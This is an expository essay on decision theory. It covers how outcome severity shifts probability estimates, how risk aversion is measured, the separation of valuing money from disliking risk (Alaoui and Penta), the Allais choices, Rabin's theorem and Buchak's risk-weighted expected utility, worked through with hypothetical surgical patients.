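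Emotion also seems to have an influence, but researchers disagree about its direction. In one set of experiments, people saw two scenarios with identical relative risks. They rated the more emotive one as riskier and responded less to differences in its probabilities. Showing them a picture of the chances reduced the difference between the scenarios. Other researchers found that, in medical judgements, people responded more to the probabilities when the outcome seemed worse. The badness of the outcome also influenced how much risk these people saw, whether or not they had the relevant probabilities.

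Numbers are still worth giving. ICD 203, a standard for American intelligence reports, assigns a numerical range to each of seven probability phrases. When readers saw the phrases alone, their interpretations agreed with the standard 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase raised agreement to 66%, and no other way of showing the ranges made much difference. But in *Risk it?* (2017), where participants met unfamiliar hazards in an abstract virtual environment, their peers' verbal descriptions of the chance of harm changed how participants behaved even when participants also had numerical estimates.

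Words and numbers may also lead people to different choices even when they understand both correctly. In a laboratory experiment, people placed a lower value on uncertain options with medium or high chances of success when the chance was described in words rather than numbers. Even participants who had translated the words into the right number did this, probably because they disliked not knowing exactly what the words meant. Someone who turns down an option after hearing that success is "likely" may have the same belief and the same utilities as someone who accepts it at 75%.

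### The cost of guessing too low

Weber explains the severity effect by the fact that underestimating a serious risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Someone who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups. When the true figure is uncertain, it makes sense to lean towards the less harmful mistake, and the worse the outcome, the stronger the reason to do so. Weber therefore regards the effect as a response to people's circumstances, not an error in their thinking.

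The same thing happens with quantities that are not probabilities. Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner gave people several estimates of a used car's value and asked them to judge its true value. Some participants were told to act for the buyer and others for the seller. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates and the sellers' agents to the high ones, although both groups had the same evidence and were answering the same question.

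Weber illustrates their model with an old Volvo. Your mechanic values it at $2,300 and your uncle at $1,800. You give the mechanic's figure a weight of 0.7 and your uncle's 0.3 because the mechanic is more expert. The weighted average is 0.7 · 2,300 + 0.3 · 1,800 = $2,150. The model then moves the estimate up or down by some fraction of the $500 difference, say a quarter, or $125. If you are buying, you will worry about paying too much and arrive at $2,025. If you are selling, you will worry about getting too little and arrive at $2,275.

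Suppose the surgeon's record is short, so that for all Ana knows the true rate of numbness is anywhere from 5% to 15%, with every rate in that range equally likely. If overestimating and underestimating by the same amount are equally bad, her best single estimate is the middle, 10%. If each percentage point of underestimation is three times as bad as a point of overestimation, her best estimate is 12.5%, the figure with three quarters of the range below it. A higher estimate would add more expected harm from overestimation than it removed from underestimation. A longer record might narrow the range to 8–12%, and her estimate would then be 11%. If she knew the rate exactly, she would have no reason to adjust it.

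This explanation fits the example of the island with the cliffs and the weather warnings, where there is no patient to protect from bad news. It fits the Ebola example less well, because the probability is given as exactly 1 in 10 and there is apparently nothing to estimate. People may doubt that the ratio applies to them, but the experiment does not show that they did.

If severity affects probability estimates because of the consequences of mistakes, the effect can also disappear or reverse. A red weather warning closes schools and empties streets, so a forecaster deciding whether to issue one may underestimate the likelihood of severe weather. In experiments by Harris, Corner and Hahn in which people estimated chances from a picture, the effect of severity seems to have depended on whether someone could act on the estimate. We should expect this if the consequences of mistakes are responsible,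 since a mistaken estimate does little harm when no decision follows from it.

Estimates also rise when the outcome is good. Weber cites an experiment by Brent Cohen and Thomas Wallsten in which people gave probability words higher numbers when the outcome was more desirable. The explanation given is that people who underestimate the chance of a good outcome may give up on it. This is plausible for a research grant, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because with some ingenuity one can find a harm in both overestimating and underestimating almost any probability.

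### Worry and attention

Weber and Hilton had suggested a simpler cause, that a grave outcome draws attention to the higher probabilities a word might cover. Somebody who hears "a slight chance of skin cancer" thinks about having cancer, which brings the higher figures to mind more readily. On this view, people choose higher figures because they are worried, not because they want to avoid a serious mistake or think the speaker is being tactful.

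*Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024) reports four studies in which probabilities were passed along a chain of five to seven groups of participants. One group turned a phrase into a number, the next turned that number into a phrase, and so on. The probabilities rose along the chain for severe, mild and pleasant events alike, so severity alone does not explain the rise. Harris and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that talking about an event, worrying or not, directs attention to its happening rather than to its not happening.

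The island experiment isolated the severity effect by changing only the consequences, so the chains do not refute it. But they mean that a rise in a reported probability is not by itself evidence of dread, because a rumour about a good job could grow in the same way as a rumour about a flood.

### When a stated chance already contains values

The three explanations differ in how far we can trust a stated probability. If listeners are correcting for politeness, the speaker still has a belief that severity has not affected, and we can learn it by asking for a frank figure. If speakers are guarding against a serious mistake, they report a figure higher than their average estimate, and we would have to ask what they would say if nothing depended on it. If worry has drawn speakers' attention to the higher figures, they may have no other estimate to report. The evidence does not single out one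 explanation, and all three may apply at once. Politeness seems most likely to matter in private conversations about bad news, and guarding against mistakes in public warnings.

A probability that has been raised because the outcome is bad can lead people to count that badness twice. Suppose another patient considering Ana's operation has a threshold of 11%. The range from 5% to 15% averages 10%, so by the threshold formula this patient should accept. But if the surgeon reports 12.5% to be on the safe side, the patient will refuse, because the surgeon's figure and the patient's threshold both allow for the harm of numbness. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since the people who hear a warning have different thresholds, and an inflated likelihood helps some and misleads others. Still, when forecasters are unsure of the chance and a missed warning could kill people,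 leaning towards the higher likelihood may be reasonable.

This kind of shading also distorts what we can infer from a refusal. Suppose there were no record, and Ben, who dreads numbness, put its probability at 15%, while Ana put it at 10%. They would appear to disagree about the facts, although the whole difference might come from Ben's violin playing. Ben's refusal at 10% committed him to the view that the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain. Refusing at 15% commits him only to a ratio above 85 to 15, or about 5.7. Because the higher probability already reflects part of his dread, anyone who worked out his values from his stated probability and his choice would underestimate how much he has to lose.

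## Valuing extra amounts less and disliking risk itself

Suppose that nothing has inflated Ben's estimate, and he really believes that the chance of numbness is 10%. So far his violin playing has explained his refusal. Clara, a third patient, plays no instrument. When no chance is involved, she feels about the cure, her present wrist and numb fingertips exactly as Ana does. But she dislikes taking chances so much that she would have the operation only if the chance of numbness were below 5%. Ben has the same threshold, so the threshold formula gives them the same ratio of utilities, although only Ben has a career to lose.

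Economists have argued about cases like these for a long time, mostly with money as the example.

### Why people turn down a fair gamble

Economists call a person risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, the economist David Friedman compares a job that pays $60,000 a year with one that is equally likely to pay $20,000 or $100,000. The average is the same, but most people would prefer the fixed salary. Friedman's explanation is that people buy the more important things first. The $40,000 that takes someone from $20,000 to $60,000 may pay for a decent home, and the next $40,000 for things they could more easily do without.

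A utility function with this property is concave, meaning its graph rises but gets flatter. The usual example is the natural logarithm, ln, which Bernoulli proposed. If u(m) = ln(m), utility rises by the same amount every time the money doubles. The three salaries then have utilities of about 9.90, 11.00 and 11.51. Falling from $60,000 to $20,000 lowers utility by about 1.10, while rising to $100,000 raises it by only about 0.51.

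The expected utility of the uncertain job is halfway between 9.90 and 11.51, at about 10.71. A sure salary of about $44,700 has the same utility. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person judges to be just as good. It is $15,300 less than the average of $60,000, a difference economists call the risk premium. The threshold formula gives 0.51/1.61, or about 32%, so someone with this utility function would take the uncertain job only if the chance of the low salary were below 32%. For someone who valued every dollar equally, the threshold would be 50%.

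Any concave function has this effect. Suppose a straight line joins the points for $20,000 and $100,000 on its graph. The expected utility of any gamble between the two salaries lies on that line, directly above the gamble's average. The curve is above the line between these points, so getting the average amount for certain always has the higher utility.

If the curve gets steeper instead, the person prefers the gamble. Friedman imagines a patient whose disease will be fatal in fifteen years. An operation would give the patient thirty years, but it kills half of those who have it. Average survival is fifteen years either way. The patient most wants to raise children and chooses the operation, because fifteen years is too short for that and thirty is enough. The same patient may be very cautious with money.

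### The Arrow–Pratt measure

The faster the curve flattens, the more cautious the person is. In the 1960s the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured this by

−u″(m) / u′(m).

Here u′(m) is the slope of the curve at the amount m, or roughly the utility of one more dollar, which economists call marginal utility. The rate at which that slope changes, u″(m), is negative when the curve flattens, so the minus sign makes the measure positive for a risk-averse person. Dividing by the slope keeps the measure from depending on the arbitrary unit of utility. If we multiplied all the utilities by a hundred, u′(m) and u″(m) would both be a hundred times larger, and their ratio would stay the same.

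The measure does depend on the unit of money. Raskin and Cochran point out that a value of 0.0001 means 0.0001 per dollar, so marginal utility falls by 0.01% with each extra dollar. For u(m) = ln(m), the slope is 1/m and its rate of change is −1/m², so the measure is 1/m. At $100 the measure is 0.01, so each extra dollar adds about 1% less utility than the one before.

Pratt showed that the premium for a small fair gamble is roughly half the measure times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For someone with $100 and an even chance of winning or losing $10, the variance is 100 and the premium is about 50 cents. The approximation is very good here, since the exact certainty equivalent is $99.50. It is worse for large gambles. For the two jobs, it gives a premium of $13,300, while the exact premium is $15,300.

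At $60,000, the same $10 gamble has a premium of less than a tenth of a cent. Someone with that much money who refuses such gambles can't have this utility function. A function that bends sharply enough to explain the refusal will usually predict absurd caution about large sums, so the falling value of money probably doesn't explain all the caution we see.

### Hansson's gambler and Watkins's cautious person

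The philosopher Bengt Hansson described a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves and refuses to swap it for an even chance of no copies or three. Because the gamble averages one and a half copies, a decision analyst tells him that he is risk averse. The gambler replies that his profession has trained him to be neutral about risk, but he has almost no use for a second or third copy. If one copy is worth 10 to him and three are worth 11, the gamble has an expected value of 5.5, less than the 10 he already has.

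John Watkins, also a philosopher, described the reverse case, a cautious person who values every dollar equally but dislikes gambling so much that they turn down bets that would make money on average. The analyst could fit a concave utility function to this person's choices too. Anyone who took that function as a record of how much the person values money would wrongly conclude that the person values each extra dollar less than the last.

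*What is Risk Aversion?*, by the philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, uses these cases to argue that the orthodox theory conflates two psychologically distinct attitudes. Ben resembles Hansson's gambler, because his values explain his refusal. Clara resembles Watkins's cautious person. Their thresholds are equal, but Ben's would rise if he gave up the violin, while Clara's would stay the same.

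### What a utility is supposed to measure

Bernoulli would have said that utility measures value. On this view, people prefer a sure billion dollars to an even chance of two billion or nothing because the first billion buys far more of what they care about than the second. The economist John Harsanyi held a modern version of this view, in which people dislike risk only because each extra amount is worth less to them than the last.

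Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, writing in 1952, took the utility function to be a summary of a person's choices under risk. Friedman thought "choice-generating function" would be a better name. Quiggin notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern also attached no normative significance to their utilities measuring more than the order of a person's preferences. If this view is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a utility function is concave because the person values extra amounts less or because they dislike risk itself. On this view, Ben and Clara have the same utilities because they would make the same choices.

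This is enough to predict how Ben and Clara will respond to other gambles on the same three outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley object that people also use utilities to explain choices and to recommend them. An adviser who tells Clara to refuse because refusing has the higher expected utility must assume that this utility exists before she chooses. Otherwise the adviser is only telling her that she should refuse because she would refuse.

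The distinction can also matter to someone interested only in behaviour. Suppose both patients wake up with numb fingertips, and a surgeon offers to restore their former state without risk. If the cure for the wrist is worth about the same amount of money to each of them, Ben would presumably pay much more than Clara to get the feeling back. Their utilities from the gambles are identical, so they would not predict this difference.

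The economist Menahem Yaari made a related complaint in 1987. He wrote that under expected utility a person's attitudes to risk and to wealth are "forever bonded together", although in principle they are different things. For example, economists had concluded that a firm that simply wants the largest profit must be indifferent to risk, because every dollar counts equally for it. Yaari's alternative theory puts the attitude to risk into the weights that people give to probabilities, as Lara Buchak later did in a different way.

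### The charge of circularity

The ratio of nineteen that explains Ben's threshold of 5% was calculated from that threshold, so the explanation is circular. The same explanation would fit Clara equally well, even though her loss is only four times her gain. Checking the ratio against Ben's other choices, such as whether he accepts the newer technique, helps only a little, because it would show at most that his choices are consistent, and Clara would pass the same check.

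The charge is also a problem for those who want to separate value from dislike of risk. If we could learn about values only by offering gambles, we could not say what it means for Clara to share Ana's values. Stefánsson and Bradley concede that the objections of Hansson and Watkins might then be "literally meaningless". Both sides therefore need a way to measure how much people value outcomes without using gambles.

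### Measuring strength of preference

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe a person who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the usual definition this person is risk averse. But suppose they value going from no oranges to three as much as going from three to eight. Three oranges then have half the value of eight for them, and so does the gamble on average. The risk itself has not affected their preference, so Dyer and Sarin call them relatively risk neutral.

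The method also lets us divide up a risk premium. In *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988), David Bell and Howard Raiffa describe someone who is indifferent between $1,500 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $5,000. The gamble's average payoff is $2,500, so the premium is $1,000. Part of it may come from valuing the first $2,500 far more than the second, which is strength of preference. The rest may come from nervousness about the gamble, which Bell and Raiffa call intrinsic risk aversion.

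To separate them, we ask the person which amount is halfway in value between $0 and $5,000, so that the step up to it is worth as much to them as the step from it to $5,000. If the answer is $2,000, the way they value money accounts for $500 of the premium and intrinsic risk aversion for the other $500. If it is $1,500, the way they value money accounts for the whole premium. If it is $1,200, someone who valued money the same way but was neutral about risk itself would settle for $1,200. This person holds out for $1,500, so they must like risk for its own sake, even though their certainty equivalent is well below the average.

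Dyer and Sarin review three ways of getting such answers and find problems with all of them. The first uses gambles and assumes that people care only about the value of the outcomes, which rules out people like Clara, who also care about risk itself. The second asks how much money the person would pay to move from one outcome to another. This works only if the strength of the preference does not depend on how much money they have, but a richer patient may offer more for the same relief. The third asks people directly which of two changes matters more to them, but no choice they make can confirm their answer.

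One experiment compared utility functions from gambles with functions for strength of preference in 29 cases, and the two matched in only three. People were risk averse relative to their strength of preference in ten cases, so a dislike of risk does not explain every mismatch. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since people find both kinds of question hard. But rough answers are enough to distinguish Ben from Clara. If Ben says that losing the feeling in his fingers would be about twenty times as bad as the cure would be good, and Clara says four or five times, his values explain his threshold without relying on gambles, while Clara's values do not explain hers.

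Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, replaces these reports with a scale of value built from a person's choices about how to trade off several goods when all of them are certain. He asks why anyone should treat the arithmetic average as the natural worth of a gamble. Someone may prefer an office at 40°F to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F, but the average temperature of 45°F doesn't measure what that gamble is worth to them.

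With such a scale, a person's choices can show a dislike of risk itself. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of a good dinner with a bad concert or a bad dinner with a good concert, and another gives an even chance that both will be good or both bad. If the values of the dinner and concert add up, the gambles have the same expected value, so someone who prefers the first must dislike risk itself. This is a strong condition, because it requires that the value of a good concert not depend on the dinner. Aumann acknowledges that such independence is only an approximation, since eating Chinese food today may change what someone wants tomorrow.

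### Alaoui and Penta's decomposition

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that expected utility can separate valuing extra money less from disliking risk, which Yaari assumed it could not do. They imagine two observers who agree that a person's utility function for money is concave. One thinks this is because the person values each extra amount of money less, and the other thinks it is because the person dislikes risk. No choice among gambles for money would show which observer is right, so Alaoui and Penta add an imaginary second good, the yardstick, to measure how much the person values money.

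They add two assumptions about the yardstick to von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The first is that, when no chance is involved, the person ranks combinations of an amount of money m and an amount of yardstick y by the sum f(m) + y. The difference between f(200) and f(100) is the amount of yardstick the person would give up to have $200 instead of $100. The second assumption, yardstick neutrality, is that the amount of yardstick a person has does not affect their choices among gambles for money.

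The result follows in a few steps. Utility must rank certain outcomes in the same order as f(m) + y, so it must be an increasing function of that sum:

u(m, y) = g(f(m) + y).

Giving the person more of the yardstick adds a constant inside g. By neutrality, this cannot change any choice among gambles for money, so it can only multiply the utilities by a positive constant or add a constant to them. Apart from changes of zero and unit, just two kinds of function behave like this:

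g(x) = x, or g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α, where α is not 0.

The exponential works because e^(−α(x + y)) equals e^(−αy) times e^(−αx), so adding y only multiplies it by a constant. If we set y to zero, we get the utility function for money:

u(m) = g(f(m)).

The function f represents the value of money, and g represents the person's attitude to what Alaoui and Penta call pure risk. A positive α means that the person dislikes risk itself, and a negative α means that they like it. If α is 0, then g(x) = x and utility equals value, as Bernoulli thought.

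To find how much each part contributes to risk aversion, we differentiate u(m) = g(f(m)) twice:

u′(m) = g′(f(m))·f′(m)

u″(m) = g″(f(m))·f′(m)² + g′(f(m))·f″(m)

Dividing the second line by the first and changing the sign gives the Arrow–Pratt measure for u. For the exponential function, −g″/g′ is α everywhere, so

α_u(m) = α·f′(m) + α_f(m)

where α_f(m) = −f″(m)/f′(m) is the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls. The factor f′(m) is there because α applies to risks measured in units of the yardstick. A gamble for dollars contains more of that risk when each dollar is worth more to the person.

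Ben and Clara fit this scheme, where f now gives the value of each outcome. For both, numbness has a value of 0 and the cure a value of 1. Ben values his present wrist at 0.95 and his α is 0, so his threshold comes entirely from his values. Clara values hers at 0.8, as Ana does. Her threshold would be 20% without her dislike of risk, and an α of about 2.75 lowers it to 5%.

Dyer and Sarin had already derived this formula in 1981, with strength of preference in place of the yardstick, and Bell and Raiffa had argued that a rational person's intrinsic risk aversion should be constant. In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025), the economist Franz Dietrich reaches the same decomposition from assumptions about welfare. Alaoui and Penta's contribution is to derive a constant α from what it would mean to have a yardstick at all. Their separation depends on extra information about what people choose when nothing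 is uncertain, so they do not show that Yaari was wrong about gambles for money alone.

### Four people with the same risk aversion at $100

Suppose one person has the value function f(m) = ln(m) and α = 0. At $100, the value of an extra dollar falls at a proportional rate of 1/100, so α_u = 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Another person values every dollar equally, so f(m) = m, and has α = 0.01. For this person, f′ = 1 and α_f = 0, so α_u is also 0.01 · 1 + 0 = 0.01. The table adds two more people.

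| Value function f(m) | f′(100) | α_f(100) | α | α_u(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(m) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2√m | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| m | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| m²/200 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Each of the four people would pay about 50 cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10. The last person values each extra dollar more than the one before, but dislikes risk enough to refuse the gamble anyway. Dietrich gives a similar set of four explanations for a single utility function.

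The people in the table respond differently to larger gambles. With $100 to start from, the person with the logarithmic value function would accept an even chance of losing $70 if the prize were above $233. The person who values every dollar equally would refuse it however large the prize. In the formula for g, with α at 0.01, this person's $100 has a utility of about 63.2, and no sum can have a utility above 100. A gain can therefore add at most 36.8, while losing $70 takes away about 37.3. This refusal seems very odd, which suggests that dislike of pure risk cannot by itself explain much caution about small sums either.

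But we could tell them apart only because their value functions had simple shapes. Alaoui and Penta show that if a person's utility is exactly logarithmic for every sum, however large or small, then α must be 0. A positive α would put a ceiling on utility and a negative α would put a floor under it, and the logarithm has neither. This sounds like a way of reading α from choices about money alone. However, someone with an α of 0.05 and the value function

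f(m) = −20·ln(1 − 0.05·ln(m/100))

would have a logarithmic utility function for every sum below about $48 billion. At $100, a twentieth of this person's risk aversion would be dislike of risk itself, and no gamble for less than $48 billion would reveal it.

### Whether there could be a yardstick

Firms have an obvious yardstick, the currency in which they count their profits. For them f(m) = m, and any aversion to risk must come from α. Alaoui and Penta use this to explain why a firm that cares only about profit might still buy insurance, which was Yaari's puzzle. (Managers who fear for their own jobs might buy it too, and then the insurance would show nothing about the firm's α.)

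A yardstick for people is harder to find. Days of holiday fail, for example, because the value of one more day depends on how many the person already has. Alaoui and Penta propose an artificial good, the share of a large group of anonymous strangers who receive a small gift. This works only if the person cares as much about the last stranger as about the first, and many people probably don't. Alaoui and Penta also offer tests that can rule out a good as a substitute for the yardstick. Elias Tsakas similarly uses a substitute good to recover beliefs. With a good that passes the tests, we could find the shape of f and whether α is positive or negative. To find the size of α, we would also need the exchange rate between that good and the yardstick.

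Neutrality is also open to question. Someone whose life is otherwise going well may find it easier to gamble with money, and a constant α rules this out if the yardstick includes those other good things. Alaoui and Penta answer that without neutrality a utility function for money would have no clear meaning, because it would depend on things the function leaves out. That is a good reason to want a neutral yardstick, but it does not show that anyone's attitude to risk is constant.

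The assumption that α is constant excludes some people who seem reasonable. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, a person's Arrow–Pratt measure is 0.01 and the value of an extra dollar falls by 0.5% per dollar. By the formula, α·f′(m) must then be 0.005 everywhere. But f′(m) falls as this person gets richer, so α would have to rise. Dyer and Sarin had noticed this conflict with Bell and Raiffa's argument that α should be constant.

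The construction also keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Splitting u into f and g allows no new utility functions, so it cannot explain choices that no utility function fits, such as those in Allais's counterexample to Independence.

Finally, Alaoui and Penta assume that a person has a single α for everything they care about. They apply this to a Formula 1 driver who is so rich that each extra dollar is worth about the same to him, but who still insures his property and spreads his investments, so his α must be positive. Since he takes great risks on the track, they infer that each further bit of racing success is worth more to him than the last, by enough to outweigh his dislike of risk. That is possible, but he may instead enjoy risk when he races and dislike it when he invests. *Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) allows for this with a model in which a person can be more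 averse to risk in one domain than in another, even when the prizes are equally good. If they are right, the driver's insurance is no evidence of how much he values winning.

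## Attitude to risk as a third ingredient beside belief and value

In 1953 Allais published a counterexample to Independence. It consists of two choices that many people make and that do not look foolish, but no utility function fits them both.

### The Allais choices

Suppose you draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between the first two options in this table and then, separately, between the last two.

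| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure $1 million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| A gamble on $5 million | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| An 11% chance of $1 million | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| A 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak gives the likely reasoning. In the first choice, the gamble could leave you with nothing when you could have had a million for certain, and the chance of $5 million does not make up for that. In the second, you may end up with nothing either way, so you might as well accept slightly lower odds for a much larger prize.

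To look for utilities that fit, we can set u($0) = 0 and u($1m) = 1, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and call the utility of $5 million x. Someone who prefers the sure million must have

1 > 0.89 · 1 + 0.10 · x, so x < 1.1.

Someone who prefers the 10% chance of $5 million must have

0.10 · x > 0.11 · 1, so x > 1.1.

No number meets both conditions, so a person who makes both choices is not maximising expected utility, however they value money.

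The table shows why these choices conflict with Independence. In both choices the options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way. Independence implies that tickets 12 to 100 should make no difference, since in each choice they pay the same whichever option you take. But they matter to most people, because they determine whether winning nothing is a remote possibility or the usual result. As Stefánsson and Bradley describe the pattern in *What is Risk Aversion?*, people care more about cutting the risk of winning nothing from 1% to zero than about cutting it from 90% to 89%.

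### Why the falling value of money cannot explain small refusals

Expected utility theory also has trouble explaining choices about everyday sums of money. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) worked out which other bets people would have to refuse if they turned down small bets only because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

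Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however much money she had. If the only reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

To see why, count the value of her last $100 as one unit. She refuses the bet, so another $110 is worth at most one unit to her. She would refuse it again if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the previous $110, and since each dollar is worth no more than the one before, it has at most 10/11 of the value of the whole. The same holds at every later step, so all the money in the world is worth at most

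1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

Losses work the other way. Her last $100 is worth one unit and the $100 below it at least one. If she were $200 poorer she would still refuse the bet, so the next $100 down is worth at least as much as the $110 above it, which is at least 1.1 units. The value goes up by a tenth with every $200 she loses. Losing $1,000 therefore costs her at least

2 · (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units,

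and no prize can make up for that.

Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion. Rabin gets similar results without assuming that people refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. For example, someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when they have $340,000.

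The economist Paul Samuelson came close to the same conclusion in 1963. A colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, and Samuelson proved that, under expected utility, anyone who would refuse that bet at every level of wealth in a wide enough range should also refuse a hundred such bets together. The chance of losing money overall on the hundred bets is about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson apparently thought people who like the package are wrongly ignoring small probabilities. Rabin thinks they are right to like it and that expected utility is the wrong explanation for refusing the single bet.

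Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People judge a bet by what they would gain or lose from where they stand now, and they mind losses more than they welcome gains. They also tend to consider each bet by itself. This still explains caution by the values people place on outcomes, but it values gains and losses rather than total wealth. So Rabin's theorem rules out one explanation of everyday caution but does not show that attitude to risk is separate from belief and value. In *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) urge economists to develop several alternatives, and add that the existing ones are also imperfect.

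### Buchak's risk function

Buchak thinks that two people can share all their beliefs and values and still choose differently, because they differ over how far to give up a guaranteed result for the chance of a better one. Her theory starts from the expected utility of an option with a good outcome G and a bad outcome B, written as

u(B) + (1 − p)·[u(G) − u(B)].

In this form the option is worth its worst outcome plus the possible improvement, weighted by the chance of getting it. Buchak sees no reason why the improvement must count in exact proportion to its probability. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the value is

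u(B) + r(1 − p)·[u(G) − u(B)]

where r is the person's risk function. It turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(q) = q, the result is expected utility. If r(q) = q², a 50% chance of the improvement counts as 25% and a 90% chance as 81%. Someone with this function is cautious, and an extra point of probability adds more weight the closer the improvement already is to certain.

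When there are more than two outcomes, we start with the utility of the worst and add each step up in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of reaching at least that level. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). So it offers a utility of 1 for certain, an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1.

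| Risk function | Value of the start-up | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| r(q) = q | 1 + 0.8 · 3 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.01 · 1 = 4.01 | Start-up |
| r(q) = q² | 1 + 0.64 · 3 + 0.09 · 2 + 0.0001 · 1 ≈ 3.10 | Stable job |
| r(q) = √q | 1 + 0.894 · 3 + 0.548 · 2 + 0.1 · 1 ≈ 4.88 | Start-up |

All three people agree about every probability and every utility.

A risk function can account for both Allais choices. If nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility x, someone with r(q) = q² prefers the sure million when 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01·(x − 1), so x must be below 2.99. The same person prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million when 0.01·x > 0.0121, so x must be above 1.21. Any x between those limits fits both choices.

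The theory also allows for moderate caution about small bets. Someone with this risk function who values every dollar equally refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because it is worth −100 + 0.25 · 210 = −$47.50 to them. But they accept an even chance of losing $1,000 once the prize is above $3,000. This only partly answers Rabin's result, which the economists Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal later extended to many theories other than expected utility, including ones like this. One difficulty comes from the person's other risks. If their wealth is already equally likely to be $50,000 or $100,000, the small bet's value rises to −$21.25, because losing it no longer always produces the worst outcome. The theory implies that they will accept the bet once they have enough other risks, but real people with uncertain incomes still refuse it.

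Buchak's formula resembles older theories in economics, including Yaari's and a version that Quiggin published in 1982 for gambles with given probabilities. Economists call such theories rank-dependent, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Real people's weights are less regular than q². Kahneman and Tversky found that people typically valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. If each dollar is worth about the same to them, they give a 95% chance a weight of 78%. A patient with Ana's utilities and that weight would refuse even a 5% chance of numbness.

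Buchak's main addition is the claim that such choices can be rational. On her view, after deciding what we want and how likely each option is to bring it about, we still have to decide whether to make sure of something moderate or try for something better. She thinks this last decision is up to each person, as their beliefs and desires are, whereas expected utility theorists think rationality settles it in the same way for everybody.

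### Two explanations of one limit

Suppose that a fourth patient, Dora, values the three outcomes exactly as Ana does, with the cure at 100, her present wrist at 80 and numb fingertips at 0, but has the risk function r(q) = q². At a 10% chance of numbness, the operation is worth 0.81 · 100 = 81 to her, so she only just accepts. Her threshold is the p at which

(1 − p)² · 100 = 80,

which is 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6%. Ana's is 20%.

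Emil, a fifth patient, maximises expected utility. He also values the cure at 100 and his present wrist at 80, but numb fingertips at −89. His threshold is 20/189, which is also about 10.6%. If Emil and Dora both say they would accept a risk of about one in ten, the surgeon can't tell from their answers that the possible loss is more than eight times the possible gain for Emil and only four times for Dora.

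One more question can distinguish Dora from Emil. Suppose that half of all wrists like theirs heal completely within a month, and the surgeon asks each patient to sign a form now, saying whether to operate if the wrist has not healed by then. The half chance of healing is the same whatever they sign, so Emil's threshold stays at 10.6%, as Independence requires. Dora's rises to about 15.6%. If she declines the operation, she has a half chance of a cure and otherwise keeps her present wrist, and this plan is worth 80 + 0.25 · 20 = 85 to her. If she agrees to it, her overall chance of numbness is p/2, and the plan is worth (1 − p/2)² · 100, which equals 85 when p is about 15.6%.

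So if the operation leaves 13% of patients numb, Dora and Emil would both refuse it today, but Dora would sign up for it next month and Emil would not. Like most people facing Allais's choices, she cares less about avoiding a bad outcome when she has no guaranteed outcome to give up.

Her answer creates a difficulty, because if a month passes and Dora's wrist has not healed, Dora will face the same choice she would refuse today and will want to cancel. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has argued that people like Dora therefore do worse than they need to. Suppose the surgeon offers Dora a small payment to leave the decision open. If she expects to cancel, leaving it open is worth 85 to her and binding herself is worth about 87.4, so she turns down the payment. She would have done better, however things turned out, by taking the payment and having the operation anyway.

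In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this depends on what Dora's options are. If Dora can decide only what to do now, she cannot choose what she will do next month, so the better plan is not open to her. If she can make a plan and stick to it, she takes the payment, has the operation and loses nothing. In either case, she has not rejected a better option that was open to her. The reply is fair, but if Dora sticks to her plan, she has to go through with an operation that she would rather not have when the day comes.

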